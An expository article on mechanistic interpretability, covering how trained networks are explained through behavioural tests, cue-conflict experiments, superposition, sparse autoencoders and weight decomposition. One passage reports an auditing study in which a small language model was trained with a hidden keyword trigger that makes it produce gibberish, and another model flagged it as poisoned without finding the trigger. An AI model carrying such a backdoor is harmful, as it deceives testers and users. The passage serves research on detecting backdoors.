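# Reductive understanding of learned solutions: explaining how a trained neural network does its task

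## What a trained network gives us and what an explanation must add

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than the developers, sets these numbers, changing them a little at a time until the network does well at a task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. The developers then have a working network and a score for how well it works, but no description of how it gets from inputs to correct outputs. The particular way it does this is its learned solution. A reductive explanation describes that solution in terms of simpler mechanisms, properties or principles that show why the network performs as it does.

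In machine learning, much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search for mechanisms in the sense used in biology, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a behaviour. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists also have reason to do this work, since they use trained networks as models of brains and of people.

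### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function *f*. With two inputs:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)

The result, *a*, is the unit's activation. A common choice of *f* is the rectifier, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Neural network models and deep learning*, a primer for biologists, Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019) treat the weighted sum as a comparison between the inputs and the weights. For inputs of a given overall strength, the sum is largest when the pattern of inputs matches the pattern of weights.

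Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input (pixel values, say), each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Without the nonlinear function, hidden layers would add nothing, because a stack of them would only compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which one layer can do. The nonlinear function lets even a single hidden layer, given enough units, approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This flexibility helps networks perform well, but it also makes it hard to infer a network's method from its performance.

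Training starts from random weights, called the seed. The procedure runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The backpropagation algorithm then works backwards through the layers and computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This rate of change is the activation of the unit where the weight's connection starts multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the summed input of the unit where it ends. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats.

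Nothing in this loop specifies a method. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, point out that when neuroscientists train networks on laboratory tasks, training fixes the output but leaves open how the network reaches it. Many settings of the weights would work. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, gives a different list of weights that computes exactly the same function.

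### Recurrent networks and transformers

Most of the networks that researchers have tried to explain in detail belong to one of two designs. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself. In the simplest version:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*W*_rec *h*ₜ₋₁ + *W*_in *x*ₜ + *b*)

Here *x*ₜ is the input at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is the hidden state, the list of hidden activations at that step. The two *W*s are tables of weights that stay the same at every step, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Anything the network retains from earlier inputs has to be in *h*, so explaining a recurrent network often means explaining how *h* changes from step to step.

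The transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the sequence. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token starts with a fixed vector, which the layers then revise based on the surrounding tokens. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but its vectors in the two sentences are very different by the end.

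Attention heads do the part of this revision that involves other positions. For each position, a head computes a score for every position it can draw on (in GPT-style models, only the current and earlier ones) and mixes information from them in proportion to the scores. A feedforward layer then transforms each position on its own. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with balanced parentheses, explains that the heads in a layer work in parallel and that each adds its own contribution to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Because a head's output is one term in a sum, a researcher can delete that term, or replace it with the corresponding term from a different input, and see how the answer changes.

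### A complete description that does not explain

Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every weight in it and record every activation on any input. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) imagined that neuroscience had succeeded completely and could measure all the connections in a circuit, all its activity, and the rule by which its connections change. They pointed out that researchers already had all of this for artificial networks, plus a full record of the training examples. Researchers could also perform virtually any experiment on these networks, but they still did not understand how the networks worked.

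Gao and Ganguli adopted the physicist Richard Feynman's standard that we understand a theory when we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For example, engineers can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without numerically simulating every case. By this standard, a perfect copy of a circuit is not an explanation, because we don't understand the circuit if we can predict what it will do only by running the copy.

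A recent experiment suggests that being able to take in thousands of numbers at once is not enough to see a network's solution in its weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on three games they had set up and gave the raw weights, some 17,000 numbers per network, to OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which could not run code or the networks. Astra reliably identified where things were on the board, though a person can see much the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first-layer weights. Astra mostly missed how the games worked. For a Whac-A-Mole game, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. The agent actually hits them with the action labelled "no-op".

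Explanation worked better for networks that Astra had written itself, weight by weight. Its network for the video game Breakout has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are not zero. Two language models separately translated it into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The comparison with the trained networks is imperfect, because the translators could use Python to analyse the weights and the reader of the trained game networks could not. Still, it suggests that the number of weights is not the main obstacle. Astra wrote its network to carry out a program, with a planned job for each unit it used, whereas training set nearly all the weights of the comparable trained network without anyone planning a job for them.

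### What a reductive explanation consists of

In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) ask what a theory of human or animal cognition should look like now that large networks can perform many of the tasks that people and animals do. They propose that it should have two parts. The first is a model that performs the task across the same range of realistic situations as the people or animals it is meant to account for. The second is a set of "reductive explanations", which reduce this model to simpler mechanisms, properties and theories of why it behaves as it does.

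A working model and a reduction each make up for a weakness of the other. A simple theory without a working model may fit one laboratory experiment but fail on the real problem, or it may be too vague to test. Without a reduction, nobody can confidently carry a working model's predictions over to a new case. Someone studying the network itself already has the working model, so the remaining work is to find the reduction.

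Carvalho and Lampinen describe four routes to a reduction:

- Researchers can trace a behaviour to properties of the training data, as when they link a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt to the way that natural data come in bursts, with many rare items.
- They can look for the mechanism inside the network, by inspecting and altering its internal states and matching them to the steps of a simpler causal model.
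- They can derive the behaviour mathematically, as Andrew Saxe and colleagues did in 2019 when they showed how the structure of the data and gradient-based learning together produce patterns also seen in children's learning of concepts.
- They can replace the network with a simpler cognitive model that predicts nearly as well, as Joshua Peterson and colleagues did in 2021 when they reduced a network model of risky choices to a context-dependent blend of older decision theories.

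These routes answer different questions. Carvalho and Lampinen themselves note that knowing which property of the data gave rise to a behaviour does not explain how the network implements it. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, by contrast, have argued that the short code that trains a network is easier to understand than the resulting weights.

A stricter list comes from neuroscience, where models are usually measured by how much of the variation in recorded neural responses they predict. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) object that a high score may only mean that one black box has replaced another. They make three demands of a model of a brain circuit beyond matching the circuit's output. Its hidden layers should carry out the same intermediate computations as the brain. It should give scientists conceptual insight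 into how the circuit produces its more surprising responses. That insight should lead to new, testable hypotheses. They tried to meet these demands for a network model of the salamander retina by reducing it to the few units that matter for a given response.

The first demand also applies to networks that don't model anything in biology. An explanation of such a network must match its intermediate steps, just as the network modeling the retina had to match the retina's. An account that predicts the right outputs through the wrong intermediate steps describes another way to do the task and doesn't explain how the network does it.

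### Same behaviour, different computation

Two small networks show how this can happen. The task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each network has two hidden units that apply the rectifier, written *r* below, and one output, which is a weighted sum of the hidden activations.

- Network A has hidden units *r*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *r*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), and its output is the first minus twice the second. It counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if it reaches two.
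- Network B has hidden units *r*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *r*(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and its output is their sum. It measures how far apart the inputs are.

| Inputs | A: hidden units | A: output | B: hidden units | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

No behavioural test on the task's four inputs can tell A from B. They give opposite answers on the input in the last row, which is outside the task. Someone who knew the two methods could have predicted this without running either network.

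Trained networks vary in a similar way. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer in each network. To test a group, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed to match. For this to work at least 90% of the time, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. These differences do not prove that the networks use different algorithms, since two networks might spread the same algorithm over different numbers of units.

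He and colleagues also proved that for every recurrent network there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs at a chosen delay. For one such pair, we cannot tell the two networks apart by setting the input and reading the output at that delay, however many trials we run. If we also record a single internal unit, we can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

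This limits what neuroscientists can conclude from a good fit. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in a simple two-layer linear network the weights and hidden activations can drift continuously while the output stays the same, so the same output does not guarantee the same weights or activations. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, cite Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets well from a false theory of how they move.

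A modern example from cognitive science is Centaur, a language model adapted to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicts new participants' choices better than classical cognitive models do. Critics found that it sometimes remains accurate without any information about the task by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices, which is not how people decide. The problem is general. As *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) observes, the best cognitive models are now often neural networks, whose algorithms researchers rarely understand.

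AI auditors worry that a model that behaves well may still contain a harmful mechanism. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. A tester who never types the keyword has no reason to suspect anything. Given the weights of this model and of a clean one, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs, but it never found the keyword or described what the model does. An auditor with only this result has reason to suspect the model but doesn't know what to guard against.

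### The steps of the work

Looking inside a network doesn't immediately explain how it works either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe several ways researchers conclude too much. A property of the input may be readable from a network's activations even though the network doesn't use it. Researchers may know that a component affects the output without knowing what operation it performs. Even a correct list of components and their jobs doesn't show how the components depend on one another. The steps below draw on the paper's principles. Researchers often have to return to an earlier step, for instance when they find that they chose the wrong parts to study.

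1. Decide exactly which behaviour needs explaining, and use behavioural tests to rule out as many rival solutions as possible.
2. Divide the network into parts and find the ones that the behaviour depends on.
3. State the algorithm: what each part computes and how the parts work together.
4. Test the stated algorithm by changing the network's internal states and comparing the results with what the algorithm predicts.
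5. Measure how much of the network's performance the explanation accounts for.
6. Check whether a different explanation would fit the same evidence, and whether this one holds for networks trained from other seeds.

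## Deciding what to explain and ruling out rival solutions from behaviour

"How does this network work?" is too vague a question to have a right or wrong answer. Before examining a network's internals, researchers have to choose which part of its behaviour to explain, over which inputs and for what purpose. They should also say in advance what result would prove the explanation wrong. They can then easily eliminate candidate algorithms with behavioural tests, which only require running the network on new inputs and recording its answers.

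### Choosing the target

A hypothetical network takes two whole numbers between 100 and 999 and outputs which is larger. It compares the hundreds digits first, then the tens digits only if the hundreds are equal, and then the units digits only if the tens are also equal.

If we ask why the network picked 812 over 345, "because 8 is greater than 3" is a complete answer, since the other digits made no difference. An explanation of how the network handles numbers that share a hundreds digit has to describe how it detects the tie and moves on to the tens digit. An explanation of the whole function has to cover both cases, as well as what happens when the two numbers are equal.

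The range of inputs matters just as much. "It compares the hundreds digits" is a correct account for pairs whose hundreds digits differ, which is about 89% of random pairs, but it gives no answer for the rest. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation's faithfulness by how closely its intermediate steps match the model's activations over a stated distribution of data. Whether an explanation is right can therefore depend on the distribution.

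How much detail the explanation needs depends on its purpose. Williams and colleagues argue that no single way of dividing up a network is correct for every purpose. Someone who only wants to predict the invented network's answers can stop at the digit rule. An engineer fixing how it handles ties needs to know which weights detect a tie. A psychologist comparing the network with people needs an explanation in steps that people might also take. An auditor has to consider rare inputs. If the network gave the wrong answer whenever one of the numbers was 666, it would still be right on more than 99% of pairs. The digit rule would then predict its answers very well but would not reveal the fault the auditor needed to find.

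Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be falsifiable. If the digit account is correct, changing the tens or units should never change the answer as long as the hundreds digits differ. Researchers can decide beforehand whether one exception refutes the account or whether they will tolerate, say, one in a thousand. Otherwise they may be tempted to patch the account after every counterexample.

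### Why high accuracy leaves rivals standing

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same coincidences. If two cues always occur together, a network can use either one and get the same score.

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) trained small networks to tell squares from circles in tiny images where every square was striped and every circle dotted, so that either shape or texture was enough to classify every training image correctly. The networks scored almost perfectly on new images of the same kind, but their accuracy collapsed when Kayyam swapped the textures, because they relied on texture, not shape. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this, because it would have contained no dotted squares.

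Photographs have the same problem on a larger scale. A photo of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a network that labels cats correctly could be using either or both.

### The shape and texture experiment

In 2018 many researchers believed that convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across an image, recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this belief against the alternative that the networks mostly use texture. The study used four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

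They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. This result was hard to interpret, because the networks had never seen such images in training and might have failed simply because the images were unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that looked more natural but had contradictory cues:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock.
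2. They collected 48 texture images, three per category. Some showed animal skin or fur, and others showed many copies of an object, such as bottles packed side by side.
3. They kept only photographs and textures that all four networks classified correctly.
4. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the texture of another, to produce 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

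People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of the 16 categories. The researchers translated the networks' more detailed labels into the same categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks classified the original photographs correctly, and people nearly always did too, so accuracy on those photographs did not reveal the difference.

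The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. Its share of shape choices was 81%. The same architecture can evidently learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on the training data.

### What the conflict test measures

Later work has found several problems with these images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the image than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) shows that removing the texture from the background raises an ordinary network's shape score about as much as retraining on repainted images does.

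The score itself can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture right on 2% receives the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%. They found that even when a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose only among the benchmark's categories, just 20% of answers matched the shape and 30% the texture. The other half matched neither and don't count towards the score.

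Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys even the shapes of small parts. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the intact images.

| | Texture smoothed | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 76 |
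| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 62 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95 | 76 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and have no built-in bias towards texture. Kayyam disagrees, arguing that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that the bias comes from the convolutional design itself. The objection about background texture does not apply to Kayyam's images, which had plain backgrounds, but they showed squares and circles, which are very different from photographs.

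Part of this dispute is about what to explain. The conflict test measures which cue the network follows when two cues disagree, while the suppression test measures which cue it needs to perform well. A network could follow texture whenever cues conflict and still perform well when texture is missing. "It uses texture" would then be a fair summary of its behaviour in the conflict test but not in the suppression test.

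### How newer vision models fare

The 2018 percentages no longer describe vision models in general. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the conflict images to models that accept both pictures and text. When asked to pick a category, these models from 2023 and 2024 chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Changing only the prompt could move one model's shape score from 49% to 72% with little effect on its accuracy, so the score for such a model depends on the prompt as well as the model.

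Training can close most of the remaining gap. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained a ResNet-50 on images that began blurred and low in contrast and colour, then gradually became clearer, as an infant's vision does. The version most strongly tuned for shape reached 90% to 94%, at some loss of accuracy. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still rely mostly on texture and that adding guidance from language shifts them towards shape.

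A high score on the conflict test doesn't guarantee that a network recognises whole shapes as people do. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a large hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images named the hidden shape only 14% of the time, against 36% for their own network. Both networks favour shape on the conflict test, but they differ in how well they combine distant parts of an image.

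### Errors, edge cases and unfamiliar inputs

Conflicting cues are one way to separate rival solutions. Williams and colleagues recommend looking more widely for behavioural signs of particular algorithms, such as odd behaviour in edge cases and patterns in how a system fails.

The number-comparing task shows how errors can do this. Suppose we know only that the network is right on 99% of pairs. It might use the digit method and occasionally misread a digit. Or it might use a magnitude method, which estimates the size of each number to within 5 and compares the estimates. Since only about 2% of random pairs differ by less than 10, the magnitude method is right at least 98% of the time. Both methods could therefore score 99%, but they would make different mistakes.

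| Pair | Digit method | Magnitude method |
|---|---|---|
| 812 and 345 | Wrong if it misreads a hundreds digit | Always right |
| 500 and 499 | Right unless it misreads a digit | Often wrong |
| 95 and 120 | Wrong, because it compares 9 with 1 | Right, if its estimates extend below 100 |

If nearly all the network's mistakes involve numbers that are close together, that is evidence against the digit method. Behaviour can rule out particular candidates in this way, but it cannot confirm the one that remains. For example, a correct answer on the last pair, which is outside the training range, would count against this version of the digit method. It would not establish the magnitude method, because a network could also line up the digits by place value and treat 95 as 095.

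Making a task harder can also help distinguish between accounts that make similar predictions on an easier version. Carvalho and Lampinen discuss a 2024 paper by Anne Collins on how people learn which responses earn rewards. When people learn about two or three objects, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm predicts much the same choices as a combination of simple association and working memory. Adding more objects strains working memory, and the predictions diverge.

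*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) used similar tests on networks that learn rankings. In each episode, the network sees eight new items, two at a time, and receives feedback on whether it picked the higher-ranked one. These pairs are always neighbours in the ranking, such as A with B or B with C. The network then has to judge pairs it has never seen together, such as B and E. Earlier training on many such episodes has fixed some of its weights, and the rest keep changing during the episode. Networks trained on eight items could also rank 20. Levine and colleagues then showed the networks one pair over and over, which disrupts the later answers of many standard learning models but not those of animals. Their networks still answered well after this repetition, unlike two comparison models.

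### Retraining the simplest network that does the task

After behavioural tests have narrowed the field, the network may still be too complicated to analyse. One option is to train a much simpler network on the same task and explain that one. Levine and colleagues describe a recipe with four steps, which they sometimes had to repeat:

1. Retrain the network with fewer and fewer parts, such as layers or changeable weights, to find the simplest design that still does the task adequately.
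2. Record the activity inside a network that succeeds, and see how its activity and weights relate to things like an item's identity, its position and the feedback.
3. Replace messy components with idealised ones, such as a set of nearly opposite weights with exactly opposite ones, and check that performance survives.
4. Work out mathematically what the idealised network does, and write it down as an explicit algorithm.

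For the ranking task, this procedure led to a network with no hidden layer. It keeps a score for each item (strictly, one for each of the two positions in which the item can appear) and subtracts one score from the other:

*d* = *s*₁ − *s*₂

The network picks the first item if *d*, the first item's score minus the second's, is positive. It changes the scores only after a wrong answer, subtracting *ηd* from the first and adding *ηd* to the second, where *η* sets the size of the correction. Suppose A should outrank B but has a score of 0.02 against B's 0.05. The difference is −0.03, so the network wrongly picks B. With *η* = 0.7, A's score rises to 0.041 and B's falls to 0.029, which corrects their order. Once all neighbouring items are in order, the network also answers correctly on pairs it has never seen.

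This is a satisfying explanation of the small network, but Levine and colleagues' own results show that the larger ones work differently. In a further test, the network learns two separate lists, A to D and E to H, and then sees only that D outranks E. It should infer that everything in the first list outranks everything in the second. Two larger designs, trained on ranking but never on linking lists, got 92% and 98% of the critical cross-list pairs right. The small network cannot do this reliably, because the new information changes only the scores of D and E, so B and F keep their old scores.

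The repetition test would not have exposed this difference, because the small network passes it too, since it stops changing once it answers correctly. Researchers who want to use a small network as a stand-in therefore need to run a wide range of tests on both networks. Even then, the small network's algorithm is only a hypothesis about the large one.

The choice of task also determines which algorithm the recipe finds. The simplest network Levine and colleagues found that could link lists needed a hidden layer and a second set of changeable weights. These let the network recall items that appeared earlier alongside the current ones and use their past results in its judgement.

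## Dividing the network into parts and finding the ones that do the work

When several algorithms are consistent with the results of behavioural tests, researchers usually have to look inside the network to choose among them. They first have to decide how to divide the network into components. This decision matters because a list of the important components explains very little if each one contributes to many unrelated functions.

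### Neurons, heads and superposition

A network's design already divides it into neurons, attention heads and layers. Researchers can switch off any of these parts without first fitting a model to find them, and they know the parts aren't artifacts of their analysis. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and several heads often share one task.

A leading explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features, A, B and C, with only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. It can give the features three directions, 120 degrees apart:

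A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two activations are then the sum of the directions of the features present. To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products and sets any negative result to zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
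| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. The scheme therefore works well if the features rarely occur together. But neither neuron represents a single feature. Setting neuron 1 to zero would erase A and weaken B and C by a quarter each, so a researcher who studied neuron 1 alone would find it hard to say what it does.

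### Directions from sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that they train on recorded activations to do this. It converts an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*(*x*), called latents, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the general form of the loss:

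loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · sparsity(*f*(*x*))

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt vector, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term penalises active latents, for example by adding up their values, and *λ* sets how heavy the penalty is. For the two-neuron network above, an autoencoder with three latents pointing along A, B and C could rebuild every one-feature activation exactly, using one latent each time.

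On real models, the reconstruction is far from exact. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million latents that OpenAI researchers trained on one layer of GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it would have with 10% of its training compute. Studying only the latents would therefore miss some of the information GPT-4 uses to predict text.

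The latents themselves can also be misleading:

- **Splitting.** A general feature breaks up into narrow ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks with none for punctuation in general. Adding more latents makes this worse.
- **Absorption.** A general latent goes silent wherever a more specific one can take over. If one latent detects the name "Lily", the latent for female names may respond to every female name except Lily.
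- **Merging.** An autoencoder with too few latents can combine features that often occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this error to the reconstruction term, not the sparsity penalty.

Training encourages absorption because it can lower the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. Suppose "female name" and "Lily" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is the sum of the active latents' values. On the word "Lily", two separate latents each have a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent that points diagonally between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. *C²R* (2026) proves for a two-latent case that two common ways of enforcing sparsity always favour splitting or absorption when reconstruction is equally good. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the latents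 match the network's own features.

### Pieces of the weights

Even a perfect list of features would describe what the network represents but not how its weights compute one feature from another. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the approach, but each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of computation.

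Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by cutting each weight matrix *W* into much simpler pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has one input direction, *v*, and one output direction, *u*. It measures how far the incoming activations point along *v* and adds that multiple of *u* to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the pieces can separate features in superposition. This version worked on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

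The 2026 method sets four requirements for the pieces:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
3. Researchers can remove any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement rules out a division that is only a lookup table. One could invent a separate piece for every training example, choose its weights to give the right output there, and declare it the only piece the example needs. A final leftover piece could make the pieces sum to the original weights. This would satisfy the first two requirements but fail the third, because leaving some of the other examples' pieces switched on would ruin the output.

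To enforce the requirement, the researchers train a second network to predict how important each piece is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then multiply each piece by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays unchanged, while a piece with importance 0 can be reduced by any amount or removed entirely. Training lowers the importances while keeping the output close to the original. The 2025 method chose the multipliers at random, whereas the 2026 method also searches for the ones that change the output most.

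Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer transformer with 28 million parameters, not counting the table that links tokens to vectors. They obtained 9,972 active pieces, of which the network needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Runs with half to four times that capacity all used roughly the same number of pieces. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active latents grew almost as fast as capacity. Transcoders are sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation, and they have the same splitting problem as sparse autoencoders.

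A single pair of pieces, in the matrices that produce the attention scores, directed attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed that attention in every head that had shown a moderate or strong amount of it. One of these heads, in the second layer, paid most of its attention to the previous token, and a researcher studying the heads one at a time would probably have labelled it the "previous-token head", even though several heads shared this work.

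The decomposition is only approximate. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With all the pieces, the loss was 2.72, but with only the pieces marked as needed for each input, it rose to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The third requirement also held only loosely. The researchers measured the change in output by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. A 20-step search for the most damaging way to remove unneeded pieces produced a divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues think that higher robustness is achievable but that demanding complete robustness would be a mistake, since a strong enough search can exploit random noise in weights that hardly matter. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

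### Recovering only the mechanisms of interest

Decomposing a frontier language model in full would take several orders of magnitude more scale. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) therefore decomposes only the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of inputs. The method trains on two streams of text. On the chosen text, a few pieces must reproduce the network's output by themselves. On ordinary text, a leftover component in each matrix stays on and does the rest of the computation.

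The researchers also train on ordinary text because a narrow set of inputs uses only some directions in the network. If they trained on the chosen text alone, the pieces could do anything in the other directions, and removing the pieces would disrupt the network's behavior on unrelated text.

They tested it on the same four-layer transformer, with the web-styling language CSS as the chosen text. The method found 1,638 pieces using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A network made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language they tried.

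In a stricter test, the researchers took a larger transformer, with 85 million parameters outside its token table, and chose two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". They picked two pairs of pieces, with one piece in each pair specific to the numpy prompt and the other to the pandas prompt, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The network then completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is better evidence than good reconstruction, because training did not reward the pieces for working after a swap.

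However, the number of pieces is not a reliable count of mechanisms. On the four-layer transformer, the targeted method found 77 pieces for these two prompts, but the same prompts use 1,708 pieces from the full decomposition. The targeted method can merge two pieces that always act together on the chosen inputs, so telling them apart requires inputs on which they act separately.

### Training a network that is easier to divide

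Another option is to build a network with fewer connections to untangle. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. At the same task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

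One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 components and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early feedforward layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

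Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the full model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

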